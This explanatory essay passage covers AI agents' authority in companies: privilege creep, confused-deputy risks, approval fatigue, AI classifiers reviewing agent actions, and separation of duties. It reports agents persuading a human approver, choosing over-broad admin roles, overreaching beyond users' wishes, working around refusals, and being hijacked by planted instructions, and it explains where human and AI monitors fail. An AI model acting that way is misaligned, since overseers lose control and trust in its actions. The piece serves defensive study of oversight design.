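One refusal doesn't show that people can generally resist an AI's persuasion. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no reliable technical barrier to back it up. The agent also may not have tried as hard as it could against a real person. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that the people were real.

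If the agent had been one of the project's maintainers, it could have approved its own change without persuading anyone, unless the project required a second maintainer to agree.

### When standing works better than persuasion

Checking who is asking exposes a false claim to authority but confirms authority that an employer has really granted. If the warehouse manager rings the purchasing manager to ask whether the agent may hold lorries, she will say yes. He can then stop worrying about the agent's right to give such orders and may never ring again. If nobody checks, a false claim can work just as well, at least once, so fraudsters choose requests that people will act on quickly and can't undo.

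Standing also matters more as a task needs more people. The thieves at Arup needed one employee to believe them. An AI system that wanted to run a warehouse would need many people to cooperate every day. Suppose a plan depends on ten people who each have to carry out one instruction, and each decides independently. These probabilities are invented:

```
persuasion, 60% agree each time:          0.6^10  = about 0.6% chance that all ten agree
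employer's standing, 97% agree each time: 0.97^10 = about 74% chance that all ten agree
```

If one person refuses, a persuader can try another, so the real gap may be smaller. But each person who refuses then knows that something odd is going on, as the maintainer did, and may warn others.

An AI manager's standing doesn't help when an order looks wrong. The baristas knew that their employer had put Mona in charge, and they still wouldn't put eggs in the oven. To get people to do something outside their zone of indifference, an AI manager would have to persuade them like anyone else, or break the task into parts that each look routine. A warehouse worker who loads an unmarked crate, a driver who takes it across town and a clerk who files the paperwork may all be doing their ordinary jobs, and they can't object to a plan they can't see. The AI manager would still need all three to turn up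 for work, but that check on its power would disappear if machines did their jobs.

Outside the company, the agent's position gives it influence only over people who want something from the company. A foundry that hopes for next year's orders will probably switch alloys when the purchasing agent asks. But a volunteer who maintains free software wants nothing from the pump maker, so the agent would have to convince her that its code was good.

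## How AI agents accumulate permissions

A company has good reason to help its own AI agent, and over a year of ordinary requests it can give the agent far more authority than anyone planned. Security specialists call this privilege creep, the growth of an account's permissions beyond what its current task needs.

### A year at the pump maker

In January, the IT department lets the purchasing agent read stock levels and draft orders, which an employee checks and sends. In February, the agent can't finish an urgent order for castings because the foundry has moved and the agent isn't allowed to correct its address. The purchasing software has no role just for editing addresses, so IT gives the agent the "supplier manager" role, which also lets it add suppliers and change their bank details. The agent then finishes the order, and the castings arrive on time.

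In April, the company connects the agent to its accounting software so it can match invoices with deliveries and release them for payment. In June, the purchasing manager goes on holiday and lets the agent use her account, where it can approve orders of up to $50,000 and open years of contract files. By September, the agent has so many quotes to compare that it starts three sub-agents, one each for castings, bearings and motors. Nobody has designed a smaller role for them, so each gets all of the agent's access. In December, the manager has been back for months and the foundry's address is correct, but the agents still have every permission they received.

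Microsoft describes a similar pattern at real companies but doesn't measure how common it is. A team gives an agent a broad role for reading data because that is quick. Later, to let the agent fix the problems it finds, the team grants broad write access instead of redesigning the role.

Each of these decisions can be sensible for the person who makes it. Suppose the supplier manager role avoids a delay in February that would cost $1,000, but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $400,000 loss. The expected loss is $400 a year, or about $8 for the week in which the agent needs the role. Granting the role for that week is worthwhile, but if the agent keeps it for more than two and a half years, the expected loss exceeds the saving. The agent keeps the role by default until someone removes it, and that person risks stopping a purchase that turns out to depend on it.

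By December, the agent can complete a purchase from a new supplier without any employee's involvement, although nobody proposed giving it that ability. Six permissions form 57 combinations of two or more, and a seventh raises the number to 120. Most of these combinations are harmless, but a company that reviews permissions one at a time checks none of the combinations. Microsoft recommends software that analyses an agent's permissions together.

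### Standing permissions in Claude Code

Some of the best data on how people loosen an agent's limits comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. It runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in its manual mode it asks the user to approve them. A user who tires of approving commands can click "don't ask again", write an allow-rule for a type of command, or bypass all permission checks.

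According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule by June 2026, and that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

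Anthropic reports that 5% of users had rules allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. A programmer may write that rule just to stop the agent asking about one test script, but it also lets the agent run Python programs that delete files or send them elsewhere. If both percentages refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent close to blanket permission.

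Part of the increase may be due to rules remaining in place, since someone who wrote a rule in March still counts in June unless she has deleted it. The figures cover one product, and Anthropic published them to argue for a different default. They also don't show what each agent could access, and an unrestricted agent in an isolated test environment may be able to do little damage.

Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and risky) reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Users who had set a different default kept it. In October, Anthropic said it would extend auto mode the following week to new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic says the classifier caught far more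 dangerous commands than people did in an experiment with 1,053 testers.

Auto mode, the new default, ignores the broadest allow-rules an agent has accumulated but doesn't delete them. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

An agent can also propose a role that is too broad. Anthropic describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier stopped it. Nothing in Anthropic's description suggests that Claude was seeking power, and it may have chosen the administrator role as an easy way to make sure the task worked. But an AI system that did want more authority could propose the same role and give that same reason.

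### What companies report

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Of the respondents, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. When asked how agents identify themselves, 43% said their organizations used shared accounts and 31% said agents worked under a person's identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

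Only 18% of respondents said an agent's own permissions usually determine what it may access. Another 23% said access usually depends on the permissions of the person making the request, as when the pump maker's agent worked under the manager's account. Just over half said agents at least sometimes inherited access meant for a person or another system. Shared accounts make this worse, because any permission IT adds to an account for one agent goes to every agent using it.

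Aembit, which sells access controls for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The 74% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, since 53% agreed only "somewhat" and nobody inspected the agents' accounts. Some respondents may have been describing agents in general, because 18% said their organizations used none. The answers about shared accounts are probably more reliable, since IT staff are likely to know those facts.

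Two other surveys also had sponsors that sell products for the problems the surveys found. Token Security paid for a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, also in January, which found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about. In another, commissioned by Strata Identity and announced in February, 84% of organizations doubted that they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

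### Delegated research at Anthropic

Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its work it delegates. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, on which an AI system leads a task if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured.

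These figures measure work, not permissions, but an agent can't complete most of an engineering task without access to the code, data and computers involved. The rise therefore suggests that Anthropic's agents were using much more delegated authority in August than in February. Anthropic produced the estimate from internal records such as Slack messages and has a commercial interest in Claude appearing capable.

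In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company screened every action before the agent carried it out. The company made more than a billion of these decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. The low rate could mean that the agents seldom tried anything they shouldn't, or that their permissions were so broad that few actions were prohibited. Mint adds that a separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people.

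### The confused deputy

An agent that has accumulated permissions may also use them on behalf of people who lack them. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the software architect Norm Hardy.

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its programs, a compiler, translated users' code into a form the computer could run and let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in the directory where it was installed, because it kept statistics there on which language features people used. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

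A user could therefore name the billing file as the destination for the extra output, and the compiler would overwrite the company's bills. The user had no right to change that file. University of Texas course slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the operating system only checked whether the compiler could write to the file, and the compiler could. The compiler had authority from the user for her files and from the company for its own directory, and it used the company's authority to do what the user asked.

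Suppose the pump maker's maintenance supervisor isn't allowed to open supplier contracts. He asks the purchasing agent why seals have become so expensive, and the agent opens the contract under the manager's account and tells him the confidential terms. The supervisor hasn't tried to trick anyone, and the software that stores the contracts has received a valid request. In January, the agent could read only stock levels, so it couldn't have answered the same question.

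Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, which are references to a file that also carry the right to use it. A user would then give the compiler a capability for her own output file, not just a file name. She couldn't give it one for the billing file, because she wouldn't have one. A company can get a similar effect by limiting the agent, for each request, to permissions that both it and the requester have:

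usable permissions = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions

Under this rule, the agent would not open the contract to answer the supervisor's question. The rule helps less when the purchasing manager makes the request, because she has broad permissions. If she asks the agent to deal with a supplier's email that contains hidden instructions, the agent may use her permissions to follow them.

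### Narrowing rights at each delegation

The sub-agents that the purchasing agent started in September should have had less authority than the agent itself. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, a paper from Huawei, argue that each delegation in a chain should narrow what the next agent may do, a property called attenuation. At the pump maker, that could look like this:

```
purchasing manager: approves orders up to $50,000 from any supplier
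  → purchasing agent: orders parts up to $10,000 from approved suppliers
    → castings sub-agent: orders castings up to $5,000 from two foundries, until Friday
```

If someone manipulates the castings sub-agent, it still can't order motors or add a supplier. It also can't give another agent permission to do these things, because it doesn't have that permission.

Ordinary access tokens don't suit long chains of delegation. Ibrahim and Li point out that a server fixes a token's contents when issuing it, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs an action the token doesn't list. They propose rechecking the whole chain at each request, along with conditions such as the time or whether the agent is running on secure hardware. They support this with formal proofs and with speed tests on synthetic data, neither of which can show how well a company would write the limits on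 what agents may do.

Even well-written limits can disappear when one system translates them for another. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. The pump maker would have the same problem if its purchasing software recognized only a general right to place orders. The castings sub-agent could then buy from any foundry, regardless of the limits in its delegation. Separate spending limits also add up, so three sub-agents with $5,000 each can spend $15,000 unless they share a budget.

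Zhou and Zhang would start earlier, when the agent chooses how to do a task. A plan that needs more access than the task really requires will still be too intrusive after a company has fitted the permissions exactly to the plan. They recommend that an agent first look for a plan that meets this condition:

permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions already granted

The agent would ask for more permissions only if no adequate plan worked within the ones it already had. In February, the purchasing agent could have asked an employee to correct the foundry's address, which would have taken a minute and required no new role.

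### Access that expires

Microsoft recommends "just-in-time" access, in which an agent normally has only a few permissions, gets others for one task, and then loses them automatically. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Expiry also means companies don't have to find and remove old credentials by hand, which they often fail to do.

Suppose the purchasing agent needs ten minutes each working day to release payments. If its permission expires after those ten minutes, the agent holds it for about 42 hours over 250 working days, compared with 8,760 hours a year for permanent access. For more than 99% of the year, a thief who took over the agent's account would find it had no permission to pay anyone. Expiry does less to prevent misuse by the agent itself, which could request the permission whenever it wanted if the system always grants such requests.

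If an agent's access expires after each task, someone has to define the task, build the software that grants and withdraws access, and decide what happens when a job overruns. A payment run that loses its permission halfway may leave half the suppliers unpaid. In Baron's survey, a third of respondents didn't know how long it took to set up and maintain an agent's logins. Of those who gave an estimate, about 40% said four days or more of engineering work per agent. The question covered authentication in general, and expiring access could take longer. Baron suggests that teams facing such work may fall back on shared accounts, inherited permissions or long-lived credentials.

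Respondents showed only moderate demand for expiring access. When asked what would most help them expand their use of agents safely, 32% chose short-lived access for each task and 52% chose seeing agents' actions in real time.

### Rules that users write

Companies could also let users set limits on agents in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. An experiment suggests that users who write their own rules are no better protected.

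Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. Participants in the third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

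| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than those with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

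The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The agent therefore asked for approval later, and participants usually gave it. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why this group approved so much. Some of its stricter members had already blocked actions with "never" rules, which would raise the approval rate among the remaining requests but can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total. Writing rules may have made people feel safer and so less careful, although Yan's study can't test this.

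The day was a simulation with nothing at stake, and more specific rules might have worked better than four broad categories. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar for the original participants alone.

The "never" rules stopped all 31 overreach actions they covered, but they also blocked 11 actions that the agent's tasks required. Participants were reluctant to use them even where they would have blocked only overreach. Every attempt to read private information in the simulation was overreach, but only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for that category. Yan had checked the experiment's categories in advance. In a separate test, a language model sorted real software tools into categories, and "never" rules based on its labels missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

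If the purchasing manager chooses "ask" for changes to suppliers' bank details, the agent keeps the permission it got in February, and the company's protection depends on how carefully she reads each request.

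## Approval requests and reviewers who stop checking

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the purchasing manager for permission to change a foundry's bank details. The change takes effect only if she clicks "approve", so under the company's rules the decision is hers. If she approves the request without reading it, the agent has in practice decided where the company sends the foundry's payments.

### Formal and real authority

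*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a principal, such as a board of directors, has the right to choose a project. A subordinate, such as management, looks into the options and recommends one. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise its own probability with more effort.

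If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore decides with probability

(1 − E) × e

Suppose the purchasing manager at first knows enough to judge 80% of decisions herself, and the agent knows enough to make a proposal in half of them. A year later she has far more requests to deal with, and the agent can read every quote and contract. With these invented figures, the balance changes as follows:

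| | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Manager informed (E) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Agent informed (e) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Manager decides | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Agent decides | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Nothing happens | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The company hasn't changed any rule, and the manager still approves every order. But the agent now decides about seven times as often.

Whether this hurts the manager depends on how closely her interests match the agent's. The model measures that match with α, the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. If α is 0.9, her expected profit falls from 89% of the best possible to 85%, and she saves a lot of time. If α is 0.3, her expected profit falls from 83% to 42%.

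The manager also has less reason to check as the agent improves. Being informed rather than relying on the agent gains her 1 − αe of the best possible profit. With α at 0.9, that gain falls from 0.55 to 0.19 as e rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A sensible manager would then check less, so a drop in E doesn't necessarily mean she has become careless.

All of this assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. An AI agent that has its own aims or makes a bad mistake could break that assumption. Aghion and Tirole note that when some options would do real harm, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the subordinate shows her verifiable evidence that rules them out. For new bank details, that could be a letter from the foundry that she confirms by phone.

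The model also predicts less checking when the principal has many subordinates or little time. A subordinate might even delay a proposal the principal would dislike, to leave her too little time to examine it properly, although the delay could make her suspicious. Some benefits of checking less probably don't carry over to software. In the model, a principal who seldom overrules subordinates encourages them to look harder for good projects, but an AI agent may not need that encouragement.

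### A dangerous command among routine ones

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic. That rate alone doesn't show that they have stopped checking, because if 5 requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.5% of all requests. An approver who rarely refuses can also have influence, as Aghion and Tirole point out, because subordinates may not propose what they expect her to refuse.

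Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some of what Claude asks them to approve. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, though, since the user may just prefer another approach.

To find out whether people check requests, someone has to show them one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

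The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers' block rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

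Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, so the experiment is probably a better guide to how people treat requests they don't much care about than to how an engineer protects her own company's database. The 89% also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

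In May and June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have given Claude different kinds of work, and another model graded the harm.

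### Fatigue, unclear requests and justified trust

Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as they handle more requests, could explain why the share of dangerous commands the testers caught fell from 17% to 5%. It doesn't easily explain why they missed about five out of six dangerous commands early in a session.

Some requests are hard for anyone to judge. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

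The users in the 80 cases had turned approval requests off, so they didn't misread one. Zhong and colleagues blame the burden of answering hundreds of requests in a session, so fatigue may still have played a part. In the 31 unclear cases, a rested and careful person could have made the same mistake. The reports can't show how common either problem is, since few people file a report when an approval request works.

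Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so reviewers are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

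The interviewees had several reasons for not checking. One worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said they read nothing because they had three hours to deliver some work. Others paid less attention after an agent had done well several times, as did 32% of the survey's respondents.

Trust of this kind can be reasonable. Suppose the purchasing manager takes 30 seconds to read a request, which costs the company 50 cents. If one request in 10,000 contains an error that would cost $500, reading each one prevents an average loss of 5 cents, so she should skip them. If the error would cost $50,000, reading each one prevents an average loss of $5, so she should read them all. But she may not know which kind of request she has until she reads it.

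People can also make errors because they trust a system too much, even when they aren't tired. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when good evidence contradicts it. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed problems that the aid didn't point out, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

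The pump maker could find out which problem it has by planting a few false requests. If the manager catches them at 9 a.m. but not at 5 p.m., she is probably tired. If she misses them at 9 a.m. too, but catches them once the request says that all future payments will go to a new account abroad, the original wording was at fault. If she catches every costly error and misses only trivial ones, her trust may be well placed.

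### Asking less often

The obvious remedy for fatigue is to send people fewer requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents and a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, n, reaches a capacity, C. After that, the share caught falls by 2 percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%:

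share caught = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer caught 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th request but only 20% from the 65th onwards. When the reviewer was sent all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64%, even though some dangerous actions then got no review.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and no people took part. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on. If real reviewers start that low, reducing the number of requests may bring them back to 17% but probably not far above it.

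In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer requests because a model had filtered them did not block more overreach, which gives little support for this remedy. But even the full 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, so reducing the number of requests could still help people who face hundreds a day.

### Asking better questions

Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. People who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Better wording may explain part of the difference. Overreach was also more frequent in Yan's experiment, where it made up 7 of the 18 requests, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People probably check more carefully when they keep finding problems.

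Even with clear wording, 12 of the 34 people in that group let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which was not part of the task.

Salerno and colleagues suggest that a request should show whether the user can undo the action. It could also show how the action fits with earlier ones. The approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) does this by linking a request to the agent's history and showing the cumulative consequences. At the pump maker, "pay $9,000 to Northern Castings" looks routine. The manager would probably read more closely if the request also showed that the agent had created this supplier on Tuesday and approved its order on Wednesday.

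Another option is to ask for approval of a whole plan, which takes one decision instead of dozens. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people give plans some thought, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step. The plan "pay this month's foundry invoices" is sensible even if one invoice has a criminal's bank details. An agent may also discover halfway through that its plan won't work and do something else.

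For work on files, people can review the changes an agent has made. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds these changes in a separate area until the user accepts them and lets the agent inspect and undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, so a user would have to catch them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and needed less input from users.

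This works because the user can still discard a changed file, but she can't take back a bank transfer, a sent email or a password that an agent has already read. YoloFS therefore still requires approval before an agent opens sensitive files. Leaving everything else to the end also has a drawback, because an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way.

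### Handing the review to an AI

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue against relying on a second AI system to review an agent's requests, although doing so could help many companies avoid most of these problems. A user's instructions are often vague, and a model has to guess what she meant, sometimes without knowing facts that would settle it. Malicious text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate the reviewing model. As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 products they examined asked people to approve actions as the agent worked, and they found none that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

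In August, Anthropic made its classifier the default reviewer for many Claude Code users. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, explains how it works. Reading files and editing them inside the project usually need no review. For other actions, such as most shell commands, the classifier runs a quick check for anything suspicious, then re-evaluates whatever it flagged with a slower check.

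The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and websites the agent reads. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve something, as it might persuade a person, and malicious instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail. If the pump maker used such a reviewer, the reviewer would receive the agent's change to a bank account number but not the letter that gave the new number.

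In an independent evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts to hijack agents in auto mode with malicious instructions succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test provides little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

The classifier did less well on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted:

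| | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee refused the action, which suggests that attentive people do catch such actions. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

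### What the AI reviewer decides

An AI reviewer decides how much authority the user has delegated. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If the manager at the pump maker told the agent to "sort out the foundry's invoices by Friday", the AI reviewer would have to decide whether that covers paying into a new account.

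Somebody also has to choose how much risk the reviewer should accept. Adding Anthropic's second check misses more overreach than using the quick check alone, but causes far fewer interruptions. A bank might have chosen differently. The classifier comes with more than twenty reasons to block an action. Users can edit its rules, but anyone who keeps the defaults accepts Anthropic's judgement.

People may disagree about what the standard should be. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers. As the "pragmatic" reviewer, the model called 87 actions safe, and as the "cautious" one, only 45. The reviewers were simulated, but a cautious engineer and one in a hurry could easily differ as much, and the same default setting would apply to both.

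The AI reviewer also determines what reaches a person. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The user takes over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Until then, she may not know that Claude tried something it shouldn't have.

An agent that is refused permission may try another way to do the task, which can also be a problem. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Anthropic instructs Claude not to work around a block, but any new approach still has to be checked. In auto mode, the classifier that blocked the first approach usually checks the new one too.

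In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the manager's E is close to zero for every action she doesn't see, so the agent that proposes the action and the model that reviews it share most of the real authority. If both miss the same problems, the reviewing model adds less protection than one would expect from its success rate.

The manager might not feel that she has lost anything. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control under all three ways of approving actions, with no reliable difference in ratings, even though those who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach.

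She can still overrule the AI reviewer or switch it off, but she needs to know what it has been approving to judge when she should. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done. But 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading an agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or had too much to read. A complete record might go unread for the same reasons.

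## Separation of duties when AI assists every approver

Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or system may complete a sensitive action alone. If the pump maker's purchasing manager approves some changes to suppliers' bank details without reading them, the company could require the finance clerk to approve them too. This protects the company only if the two approvers make different mistakes, and they may make much the same ones if both take advice from the same AI model.

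### Two keys

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to prefer locks that need two keys over locks that need one. Different people or programs can then hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Their examples were safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command.

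Accountants had long used the same idea, and David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their example, a company splits a purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorizing the payment. Someone who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived, but if four people each handled one step, they would have to conspire to do this. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random, so that conspirators couldn't count on handling the same transaction. A company can also check its records against the physical world, and *Commercial Security*, a Cambridge University page on their work, gives the example of counting the stock and the money.

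In banks, the person who enters a payment usually can't release it. Nash and Poland describe a widely used product for financial transactions that enforced a more flexible rule. A clerk could enter some payments and approve others, but not do both for the same payment. Many software teams similarly don't let programmers approve their own changes for release.

Software enforces these rules by comparing accounts, and it can't detect whether the same model is behind two of them. The pump maker could let one of its sub-agents place orders, another approve them and another pay. Every purchase would then pass through three accounts, but the same model would make all three decisions. Two employees who want to steal together have to find each other first, and either might report the other. Copies of one model may not need to communicate, since the same documents and instructions can lead them to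 the same decision.

### What a second approver adds

Suppose each of two approvers misses a bad request with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability q². If their mistakes are related, the correlation between them is

ρ = (P − q²) / (q(1 − q))

where P is the probability that both miss. The correlation ρ is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for approvers who always miss the same requests. Rearranging gives

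P = q² + ρq(1 − q)

In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, q was 0.11 for the classifier and 0.864 for the human testers. Pairs of equally good reviewers would do as follows:

| Each reviewer misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | Both miss, ρ = 0.5 | Both miss, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.2% | 6.1% | 11% |
| 86.4% | 74.6% | 80.5% | 86.4% |

Two independent reviewers as inattentive as the testers would still catch only about 25% of bad requests. Correlation between their errors would barely change that figure, but it matters a great deal when reviewers are good. If each reviewer misses 1% of bad requests, two independent reviewers both miss 1 in 10,000, while two whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 both miss nearly 11 in 10,000.

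The formula also gives the share of one approver's misses that the other catches:

(1 − q)(1 − ρ)

For q = 0.11, this is 89% if the approvers are independent and 44.5% if ρ is 0.5.

All of this treats q, the chance that an approver misses a bad request, as fixed, but people may check less when they know that someone else will check too. If adding a second approver raises each person's q from 0.11 to 0.3, even independent approvers will both miss 9% of bad requests, which is barely better than the 11% that one careful person would miss alone.

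### Three approvals at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. One person had entered the payment, another had checked it, and a Citibank manager had given final approval.

Citibank's software could make this interest payment only by treating the whole loan as repaid, so staff had to fill in three fields to direct the principal to an internal account. They filled in only one, which all three people believed was enough. The correct procedure was in the bank's manual. The screen displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't include the amount, and they were expecting the interest to leave.

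Citibank found the mistake the next day. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others refused to return more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). A trial court let them keep the money in 2021. An appeals court threw out that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), and Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020).

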